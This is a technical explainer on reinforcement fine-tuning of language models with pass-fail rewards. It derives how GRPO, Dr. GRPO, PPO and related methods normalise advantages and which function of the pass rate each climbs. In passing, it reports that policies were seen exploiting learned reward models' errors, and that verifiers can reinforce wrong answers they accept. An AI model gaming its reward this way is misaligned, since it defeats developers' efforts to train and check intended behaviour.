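# Pass-fail rewards and advantage normalisation in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

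## What are pass-fail rewards and normalised advantages?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by sampling one token after another. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text, then fine-tune it for particular uses. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write example answers. The method suits mathematics and programming best, because a computer can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests.

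The simplest reward such a check can give is a pass-fail reward, which is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. Before updating the model, training software usually subtracts an average from this reward and often divides the result by a standard deviation. This is called advantage normalisation, and its result, the advantage, is the attempt's weight in the update.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. Here the actions are tokens, and a whole answer is one attempt. The automatic check is called the verifier. A single training step runs as follows.

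1. Draw a prompt from a collection of problems with checkable answers.
2. Have the policy write G attempts at it. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ. Together they form a group.
3. Run the verifier on each attempt, which gives G marks of 1 or 0.
4. Convert the marks into G advantages. A positive advantage will make an attempt more likely, a negative one less likely.
5. Adjust the model's parameters accordingly, and start again with the updated policy.

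Real runs process many prompts at once. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, for a total of more than five million attempts over 10,400 steps.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) distinguishes four steps, each handled by a different component: the model generates answers, the verifier marks them, a formula turns the marks into advantages, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters. The formula doesn't check whether the marks are correct, so if the verifier accepts a wrong answer, that answer becomes more likely.

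The quantity that all this should raise is the pass rate, p: the probability that one attempt by the current policy at a given prompt passes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write it as a sum over the set C(x) of correct answers to prompt x,

$$p = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters θ answers x with y. Nobody observes p directly; the share of passes in a group estimates it. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes, which for a single prompt is $1-(1-p)^k$. A policy that passes a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of about 0.90.

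Pass@k matters before training as well as after it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured the pass@8 of several untuned models to see whether they could produce correct answers at all, because training has nothing to reinforce if the policy never samples one. Davis and Recht find the same limit in their analysis and add that refining the update rule cannot overcome it.

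### The policy gradient and its baseline

Step 5 needs a direction in which to move the parameters. The obvious one is the gradient of p, but two things stand in the way: nobody can list every possible answer, and a verifier that returns only 1 or 0 has no useful slope. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard way round both, a family of algorithms that he named REINFORCE. It rests on an identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. With R(y) for the mark of answer y,

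$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

To compute the policy gradient, we sample some attempts, find the change in parameters that would make each one more likely, multiply each change by that attempt's reward, and average the results. This requires only the samples and their rewards, so the verifier can be any program.

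When passing answers earn a reward of 1 and failing answers earn 0, the update amounts to supervised training on the model's own passing answers, and failing answers contribute nothing. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a passing answer gets the same weight, whether or not it helped the model pass.

The reward in this formula can give way to the reward minus some reference value b, the baseline. The general update already had a place for one, as the survey chapter *REINFORCE Algorithms* sets it out. As long as b does not depend on the attempt it is subtracted from, the expected gradient stays the same:

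$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters, so a push applied equally to every answer goes nowhere on average.

A baseline does change the noise in the gradient estimate. If the policy passes a prompt nine times in ten, raw rewards give nine attempts in ten the same upward push, however different they are, and those pushes cancel only over a great many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 gives each pass a weight of +0.1 and each failure a weight of −0.9. If the attempts' individual gradients are of similar size, the noise grows with the average squared weight, which falls from 0.90 to 0.09.

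The usual baseline is the mean reward of the group. This mean includes the attempt's own reward, so b depends on the attempt and the proof does not strictly apply. Bay and Yearick compare the group mean with a leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the *other* attempts, to which the proof applies exactly. The group-mean advantage is just the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 for a group of eight, so a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference.

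### PPO

The policy gradient holds for attempts that the current policy wrote, so after one update the old attempts are, strictly speaking, out of date. But sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers want to make several updates from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO at OpenAI to make that safe (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later adopted it for language models.

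PPO tracks, for each token, the ratio between its probability under the policy now and its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It then maximises, over all tokens,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the old policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective improves as the probability climbs to 0.12 and is flat from there on. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops improving at 0.08. The minimum keeps the correction alive in the remaining case, where earlier updates have moved a token the wrong way: clipping then does not apply, and the gradient pulls the token back. On the first update every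 ratio equals 1, and the gradient is simply REINFORCE with advantages as weights.

Schulman and colleagues supported clipping with experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update. Settings for language models vary widely. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, gives limits of 0.2 below and 0.28 above, whereas DeepSeek set ε to 10 in one stage of training R1, which leaves hardly any limit.

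For its baseline PPO normally uses a value model, a second network that learns to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. Schulman and colleagues also allow for an entropy bonus. Entropy is a measure of how spread out the policy's choice of next token is:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69; a choice that is 99% certain between two gives 0.06. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, treat the high-entropy positions in an answer as decision points, where the model has several plausible ways to continue. A bonus for entropy discourages the policy from settling on one of them too early.

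### GRPO

The value model is the expensive part of PPO. It is typically about as large as the policy itself, and Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, saw a further difficulty: the reward normally arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a network whose predictions are accurate at every token before it. Their remedy, GRPO, does away with the value model and samples a group of attempts at each prompt. The average reward of the group serves as the baseline, and the group's standard deviation sets the scale:

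$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt i, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token of attempt i gets the same $A_i$. GRPO keeps PPO's ratios and clipping, and its original formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes both methods as comparing a reward with the expected reward for that prompt. PPO learns this expected reward, while GRPO estimates it from the other attempts.

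GRPO was first used with a learned reward model, a network trained to rate answers, rather than with pass-fail rewards. Shao and colleagues scored 64 attempts per question this way and raised a 7-billion-parameter language model's score on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. They justified comparing attempts within a group partly on the grounds that reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation makes obvious sense for a reward model's scores because they have no natural unit, but the case is less obvious for pass-fail marks, which do have one.

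A year later DeepSeek used the same formula with a different reward to train R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 work. Rules checked whether the answer was correct and whether it followed the required format. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models' errors in long training runs. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Pairing GRPO with a correctness check became a standard method.

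Both DeepSeek runs also used a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. In PPO for language models, the penalty is normally subtracted from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term, so the advantage depends on rewards alone. Many developers now leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues explain that a learned reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, so the policy must stay close to that text, but a verifier that checks answers doesn't have this limit. Memory can also be a reason. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics questions, reports that the policy and a reference model together did not fit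 in the memory of the two processors available. Some developers still use the penalty. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) reports runs with groups of eight and a penalty coefficient of 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath.

### Two passes out of eight

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The mean of the marks is 2/8 = 0.25. The two passes lie 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below, so the standard deviation is

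$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} = 0.433.$$

| | Mark | Minus the mean | Minus the mean, divided by 0.433 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 passing attempts | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 failing attempts | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Subtracting the mean gives the failures a weight of their own, which the raw marks did not. It also balances the group: the advantages add up to zero, and each pass weighs three times as much as each failure because there are three times as many failures. The division leaves that proportion alone and multiplies everything by 2.31. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, with 7 in place of 8 under the root, gets 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

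Dividing by the group's standard deviation has the same effect on this one prompt as a larger learning rate, but the multiplier depends on how many of the group's attempts passed. If four of the eight attempts had passed, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 and the multiplier 2. Dividing therefore changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, and Davis and Recht show that this changes the function of the pass rate that training maximises.

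### Two separate choices

A pass-fail reward scores each attempt, and normalisation then adjusts that score. Most current training on checkable problems uses both. As *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes, the verifier first gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, then GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. GLM-5's training on mathematics, science and code follows this pattern with groups of 32. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses GRPO to train specialist models in separate domains, although distillation has replaced the later stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

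A developer can change the reward and keep the algorithm. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models, describes using GRPO first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and then on general conversation. For conversation, a second language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the fraction of the criteria that the answer meets. GLM-5's last training stage uses no reward. It replaces the advantage in the loss with a comparison between the model's probability for each token and a teacher model's. This comparison needs no group average, so the stage uses only one attempt per prompt.

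The rescaling can also change. GLM-5's training on agent tasks, such as writing software or searching the web over many steps, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Aryabhata 2's training does the same. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that drops both this division and the division by answer length. They also note that reinforcement learning more commonly computes the standard deviation over a whole batch, which scales every prompt in the batch by the same factor. Normalisation can even be skipped altogether. *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) tested using rewards of +1 and −1 directly as advantages. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at about 38%, compared with 37% for the normalised version, but after 280 steps instead of 140.

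## What does a pass-fail reward become after normalisation?

In the earlier example of eight attempts with two passes, GRPO turned each 1 into +1.73 and each 0 into −0.58. These values depend only on the group size and the number of passes, so a short calculation gives them for any group.

### The two advantages

Suppose k of G attempts pass, with at least one pass and at least one failure. The mean mark is k/G. Each pass lies (G − k)/G above the mean and each failure lies k/G below it, so the variance is

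$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\left(\frac{G-k}{G}\right)^2 + (G-k)\left(\frac{k}{G}\right)^2\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2},$$

and the standard deviation σ is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Dividing the two distances by σ gives the two advantages:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = +\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) contains the same derivation, written in terms of the share of passes. For a group of eight the values are:

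| Passes out of 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each pass | +2.65 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.38 |
| Advantage of each failure | −0.38 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. A single pass in a group of $G$ attempts gets $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.94 in a group of 64. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are much smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the difference for a group with one pass at a factor of about 3 with 8 attempts and up to 10 with 64 to 128.

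When every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails, σ is zero and the formulas are undefined. The group then contributes nothing to the update, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Rewards of 0 and 10

The size of the reward does not appear in either formula. Suppose a failure earns reward a and a pass earns reward b, with b greater than a. Compared with rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation by b − a, so the factor cancels in the division. Rewards of 0 and 1, of −1 and +1, and of 0 and 10 therefore give identical GRPO advantages. Changing the reward for wrong answers from 0 to −1 does not discourage them more strongly.

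Tan, Tian and colleagues ran into this while training a model to answer questions about videos, as they describe in *Video-ToC* (2026). They wanted to pay more for questions that need reasoning. To find out which those were, they had a model answer each question eight times without reasoning, and set the reward for a correct answer to $e^{-\alpha/8}$, where α is the number of times it was right. A question that it never got right this way would earn 1, and one that it always got right would earn 0.37. But all the attempts in a group answer the same question, so every pass in the group earns the same amount, and GRPO's division removes it. Tan and colleagues worked through the algebra, saw that their reward would have no effect, and multiplied the finished advantage by $e^{-\alpha/8}$ instead. Accuracy on three video benchmarks came out 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary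 GRPO. (They use the sample standard deviation, which does not affect the cancellation.)

In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the mean still removes any constant added to all the rewards, but multiplying the rewards by 10 now multiplies the advantages by 10. If the factor is the same for every prompt, this hardly matters in practice. *BNPO* (Xiao, Zhang and Cao, 2025) points out that training software commonly limits the length of the gradient, so a constant factor drops out. If the factor varies from prompt to prompt, it acts as a weight on the prompts, which is what Tan and colleagues intended.

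This holds for rewards with two values. With three or more, normalisation still cancels the overall scale, but the relative spacing between the values affects the advantages.

### The update from one group

Write $s_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of attempt i. On the first update after sampling, GRPO moves the parameters along

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, s_i .$$

Since there are only two advantages, the sum splits into two. Let $\bar s_{\text{pass}}$ be the mean of $s_i$ over the k passing attempts and $\bar s_{\text{fail}}$ the mean over the G − k failing ones. Then

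$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar s_{\text{pass}} - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar s_{\text{fail}}\right] = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}\big).$$

The factor in front is σ again:

$$g = \sigma\,\big(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}\big).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds exactly for any group size and any policy. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already written GRPO's update in this form in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, and they credited earlier work by Deng and colleagues.

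It may seem odd that GRPO divides by σ and ends up with an update proportional to σ. The reason is that centring alone already produces a factor of σ². If we stop there, as Dr. GRPO does, the update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}})$, and GRPO's division takes away one of the two factors. In general, dividing the centred marks by any number D gives

$$g = \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}\big).$$

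For a given group, all these methods move the model in the same direction, away from the average failure and towards the average pass, and differ only in how far they move it.

### Which function of the pass rate does training climb?

A training run averages such updates over many groups and many prompts. To see what they add up to, we need the average of $\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}$. The policy gradient formula says that ∇p is the average of the mark times $s_i$. Only passes have a mark other than zero, and they make up a share p of all attempts, so the average $s_i$ among passes is ∇p/p. Over all attempts $s_i$ averages to zero, which forces the average among failures to be −∇p/(1 − p). The difference between the two is

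$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

In a large group, σ² is close to p(1 − p). Dr. GRPO's factor of σ² therefore cancels the denominator p(1 − p) and leaves ∇p, while GRPO's factor of σ leaves $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The factor multiplying ∇p is called the method's difficulty weight because it depends only on how often the policy passes the prompt.

Davis and Recht concluded that, in general, a difficulty weight is the derivative of some function h of the pass rate p, and training with that weight performs gradient ascent on h(p) averaged over the prompts. If the weight is positive, h increases with p. Developers usually present the choice of advantage as a way to reduce noise, but it also determines h.

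Davis and Recht's version also holds for small groups. The difficulty weight is the weight an attempt would get if it passed minus the weight it would get if it failed, averaged over all possible counts of passes among the other attempts.

REINFORCE with raw rewards gives a pass 1 and a failure 0, whatever the other attempts do. The difference is always 1, so training follows the gradient of p, the probability of a pass. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the objective, and Dr. GRPO also follows the gradient of p, scaled by the constant (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of attempts in the group.

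**Training on passing attempts only.** Here the developer discards the failures and averages $s_i$ over the k passes. Raw-mark REINFORCE also ignores failures, but it divides the sum by G, the number of attempts, where this method divides by k. That one change of denominator replaces p by approximately log p. With G attempts the difficulty weight is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p},$$

which approaches 1/p, the derivative of log p, as G grows. At a pass rate of 50% and G = 8 the weight is 1.99, against a limit of 2. At a pass rate of 1% it is 7.7, far below the limit of 100, because eight attempts will usually include no pass at all.

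Supervised learning normally maximises the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its method, MaxRL, on this connection. It also identifies exactly what a finite group climbs when averaging over passes:

$$\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{pass@}2 + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{G}\,\text{pass@}G .$$

With one attempt this objective is p, and as G grows it approaches log p plus a constant. Sampling more attempts therefore changes the objective as well as making the gradient estimate less noisy, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces the noise. To reduce noise further, MaxRL's practical version also uses the failed attempts. It subtracts the group mean from each reward and then divides by that mean, so a single pass among eight attempts gets +7 and each failure gets −1.

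**GRPO.** For large groups the function is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, and Davis and Recht's derivation takes three lines. It begins with the gradient of this function and ends with GRPO's advantage. The first line is the chain rule. The derivative of $2\arcsin u$ is $2/\sqrt{1-u^2}$, the derivative of $\sqrt p$ is $1/(2\sqrt p)$, and their product at $u = \sqrt p$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

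The second line replaces ∇p by the policy gradient formula, with R for the mark of an answer y:

$$= \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the mark, since a mark that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). The third line subtracts p from R, which is allowed because a baseline does not change the expected gradient:

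$$= \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The fraction is GRPO's advantage, with the true mean and standard deviation in place of the group's. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same result and stresses that a real group gives only noisy estimates of the true values. The error can be large. Bay and Yearick calculated that a group of eight produces on average 93% of the large-group update when the pass rate is 50%, but only 54% when it is 5%.

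These functions are easier to compare through the value each one puts on a given improvement:

| Method | Function climbed | Difficulty weight | Gain from 1% to 4% | Gain from 50% to 60% | Gain from 96% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Passing attempts only, large groups | log p | 1/p | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

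*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) shows that if pass rates are plotted as the arcsine of their square root, GRPO's expected update gives equal weight to equal distances, except near the two ends, where small groups often all pass or all fail. Statisticians have long used this scale for proportions because the sampling noise of an observed proportion is about the same everywhere on it. GRPO therefore gives as much weight to raising one prompt's pass rate from 1% to 4% as to raising another's from 50% to 60%.

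The same reasoning covers many other methods. Davis and Recht note that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation leads to a function close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues at Meta work out the objectives of more than two dozen advantage formulas. Nine of them climb p, up to a constant factor, and differ only in their baselines. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also show how to start from a function and derive the advantage. To climb a function h, a developer can multiply each centred mark by the derivative of h, evaluated at the group's share of passes.

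### Update size is not difficulty weight

GRPO's difficulty weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. A lone pass among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, against +1 in an even group. From either fact it is easy to conclude that GRPO makes its largest updates on the hardest and easiest prompts. But the identity for a single group gives a different answer. These are the factors that multiply $\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}$ in a group of eight:

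| Method | Factor | 1 pass of 8 | 4 passes of 8 | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Dr. GRPO | $k(G-k)/G^2$ | 0.11 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Division by the mean | $(G-k)/G$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 175% |

GRPO's factor is largest for an even split and falls off on both sides, even though its difficulty weight is larger at the extremes. This is because the weight multiplies ∇p, which is small there. ∇p equals p(1 − p) times the average difference between passing and failing gradients. At a pass rate of 5%, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, and a weight of 4.6 raises it to 0.22. At 50%, it is 0.25, and a weight of 2 raises it to 0.50. GRPO therefore offsets part of the shrinkage at the extremes, while Dr. GRPO offsets none of it.

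So the claim that GRPO favours extreme prompts is true only relative to Dr. GRPO. A prompt with one pass in eight gets 66% of the factor of an evenly split prompt under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. *DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes GRPO as the standard and describes Dr. GRPO as adding a weight proportional to σ, which favours prompts of medium difficulty. Of the methods in the table, only division by the mean gives the hard prompt a larger factor than the evenly split one, and its factor for an easy prompt with seven passes in eight is 0.13.

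Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, traces the confusion to mixing up the objective that training climbs on average with the update that a single group produces. Training only on passing attempts shows the difference. As the group grows, the difficulty weight approaches 1/p and so has no upper limit, yet each update is a plain average over the passing attempts, with the same factor of 1 whether one attempt passed or seven. Hard prompts rarely produce a pass, but when they do, they get the same full-sized update as easy prompts, whereas REINFORCE would scale the update down to an eighth for one pass in eight attempts.

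The factors in the table equal the relative lengths of the updates only if $\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}$ is equally long for both groups. In practice, this difference is longer when a group has only one pass, because that attempt's quirks are not averaged out. In the extreme case, the gradients of different attempts would be equally long and at right angles to one another, and the squared length of the update would depend only on the sum of the squared advantages. For GRPO, that sum is G in every mixed group. Even then, the extreme prompts would not get the largest updates, because all of GRPO's updates would have the same length, though those from lopsided groups would contain more noise.

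Zheng warns that when experiments compare these methods at a fixed learning rate, changing the advantage formula changes the overall step length as well as the balance between prompts, so a better score may come from longer steps alone. In the table, GRPO's factors are two to three times those of Dr. GRPO.

### Where these results hold

The identity and the objectives describe only the first update after sampling, before PPO's clipping takes effect, and they leave out the KL penalty and the division by answer length. Thrampoulidis and colleagues state that $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is GRPO's objective only when each batch is used for a single update, and that the clipped objective used for repeated updates does not lead to it.

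Software also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show in a plot that GRPO's objective gets closer to plain p as the constant grows. The constant also makes the reward's size cancel less completely when the reward is very small, because the standard deviation is then no longer much larger than the constant.

Bay and Yearick tested their formulas in a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight, and the measured updates matched the predictions. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so an update on one prompt could not affect another. The identity still holds for each group in a language model, but because all prompts share the same parameters, it does not predict how an update on one prompt will change the pass rate on the rest.

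That interaction is the main reason the choice of objective can matter. With only one prompt, every increasing function of p has its maximum where p does, so all these methods have the same optimal policy and differ only in how they approach it. The same is true of many prompts if the model is expressive enough to solve them all, because, as Davis and Recht point out, the best policy then puts all its probability on correct answers, whichever function is used. They see no general reason to prefer any function to p itself, and compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

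The objectives can rank a change to the model differently when it raises the pass rate on one prompt and lowers it on another. Suppose a change raises the pass rate on a hard prompt from 1% to 4% and lowers it on another prompt from 60% to 50%. Summed over the two prompts, the raw pass rate falls by 0.07. On GRPO's arcsine scale the two effects almost cancel, and on the logarithmic scale the change is a gain of 1.2.

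## Should hard prompts count for more than easy ones?

Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight that GRPO gives to very hard and very easy prompts as a mistake and call it the question-level difficulty bias. They take the average pass rate as the goal of training. The gradient of the average pass rate contains no standard deviation, so a method that divides by the standard deviation estimates the gradient of a different objective and is biased in that sense.

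Their experiment does not show that this bias is harmful. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Dr. GRPO removes both the division by standard deviation and the division by answer length, and the main difference they report is in answer length.

A weight of 1 raises the average pass rate at least as much as any other weighting over a single very small step of fixed length, because it follows the gradient, the direction in which the average pass rate rises fastest. But the best weighting depends on the goal. For pass@8 it is the derivative of $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 5.6 at a pass rate of 5% and 0.06 at 50%. Zheng calculates the gain per unit of step length for a family of weights and also finds that the best one depends on how the developer will evaluate the model. Anyone who wants the average pass rate but favours another weight needs a reason that goes beyond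 that one small step, based on how long a step the training can safely take or what the policy will be able to learn later.

### How much signal the division moves

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, measured over 64 attempts per problem. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and passed every attempt on 7.2%. For a problem with pass rate $p$, the expected size of the update in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO and $p(1-p)$ under Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick used these values to calculate what share of the total (the gradient mass) came from each level of difficulty.

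| Pass rate of the problem | Share under Dr. GRPO | Share under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| From 40% to 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

Dividing by the standard deviation nearly doubles the share of the extreme problems, both very easy and very hard, because GRPO gives the same weight to a problem with a 95% pass rate as to one with a 5% pass rate.

The shift is much smaller with small groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, the extreme prompts' share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because eight attempts at such a prompt often all pass or all fail. Even so, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 99% under GRPO, compared with 88% under Dr. GRPO. However, the simulation left out the possibility that progress on a hard prompt worsens performance on other prompts, which can happen in a language model.

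### Normalisation as a step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way to set the step size for each prompt. A gradient gives the slope at the current parameters, and a step is safe only while that slope stays roughly right. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, and a standard rule sets the step size to 1/L, where L is the largest curvature possible along the step.

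The pass rate p on one prompt follows an S-shaped curve as the model's preference for the correct answer grows. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and bends sharply only in between. Ge and colleagues derive an upper bound on this curvature for a simplified policy, in which each question has exactly one correct answer and the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. The bound is $4X^2p(1-p)$, where X is a constant that reflects the size of the model's features. Training can therefore take a longer step on a prompt with a 5% pass rate than on one with a 50% pass rate.

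Taken literally, the 1/L rule would divide by the variance $p(1-p)$, whereas GRPO divides by its square root, σ. The difference arises because the curvature can grow during a step, so it must be bounded along the whole step. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature stays below $\tfrac52 X^2\sigma$ within a distance σ/X of the current parameters. The gradient of p has length at most $2X\sigma^2$. Dividing it by σ and multiplying by their step size of $2/(5X^2)$ gives a move of at most 0.8σ/X, which is within that distance.

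From this they derive a guarantee on how fast training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. GRPO's bound equals the bound without division multiplied by

$$C = 2.5 \times \text{the average of } \sigma \text{ over prompts and steps},$$

so the division improves the guarantee whenever the average σ is below 0.4. In their runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, C ended at 0.28 on easier problems and 0.45 on harder ones. A better worst-case bound doesn't have to mean faster training, though, and C was already below 1 early in those runs, when the methods performed alike. The proof also requires the gradients of different prompts to be at right angles. That was nearly true at the start of training and became less so as it went on.

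Measurements on the real model gave some support to the link between curvature and reward variance. Ge and colleagues used the diagonal Fisher information, a common stand-in for curvature. They found that it had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same point in training, but found no correlation between different points.

The experiment tested the effect of division by comparing three treatments of the centred marks: dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing. The batch version is a control because it rescales all prompts alike. All runs used groups of eight, and the table gives average accuracy over three seeds. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

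| Model and test | Per-prompt division | Whole-batch division | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K, easier part | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K, harder part | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| 7B, its own training problems from MATH | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, per-prompt division scored highest on every test, but it led whole-batch division by only 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, and scores varied by up to 1.5 points between seeds. The reported runs used the learning rate that worked best without division, so poor tuning of a competing method does not explain the result. The lead emerged between steps 100 and 300, when pass rates had come to differ more between prompts.

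At 7 billion parameters, the three methods differed by at most 0.7 points, close to the 0.6-point spread between seeds. The model already solved 68% of these problems before training, so few prompts still gave any signal, and those few had similar pass rates. In another 7B comparison, on harder problems and with a single seed, per-prompt division scored about 2 points higher than whole-batch division and about 6 points higher than no division on AMC, an American school mathematics competition.

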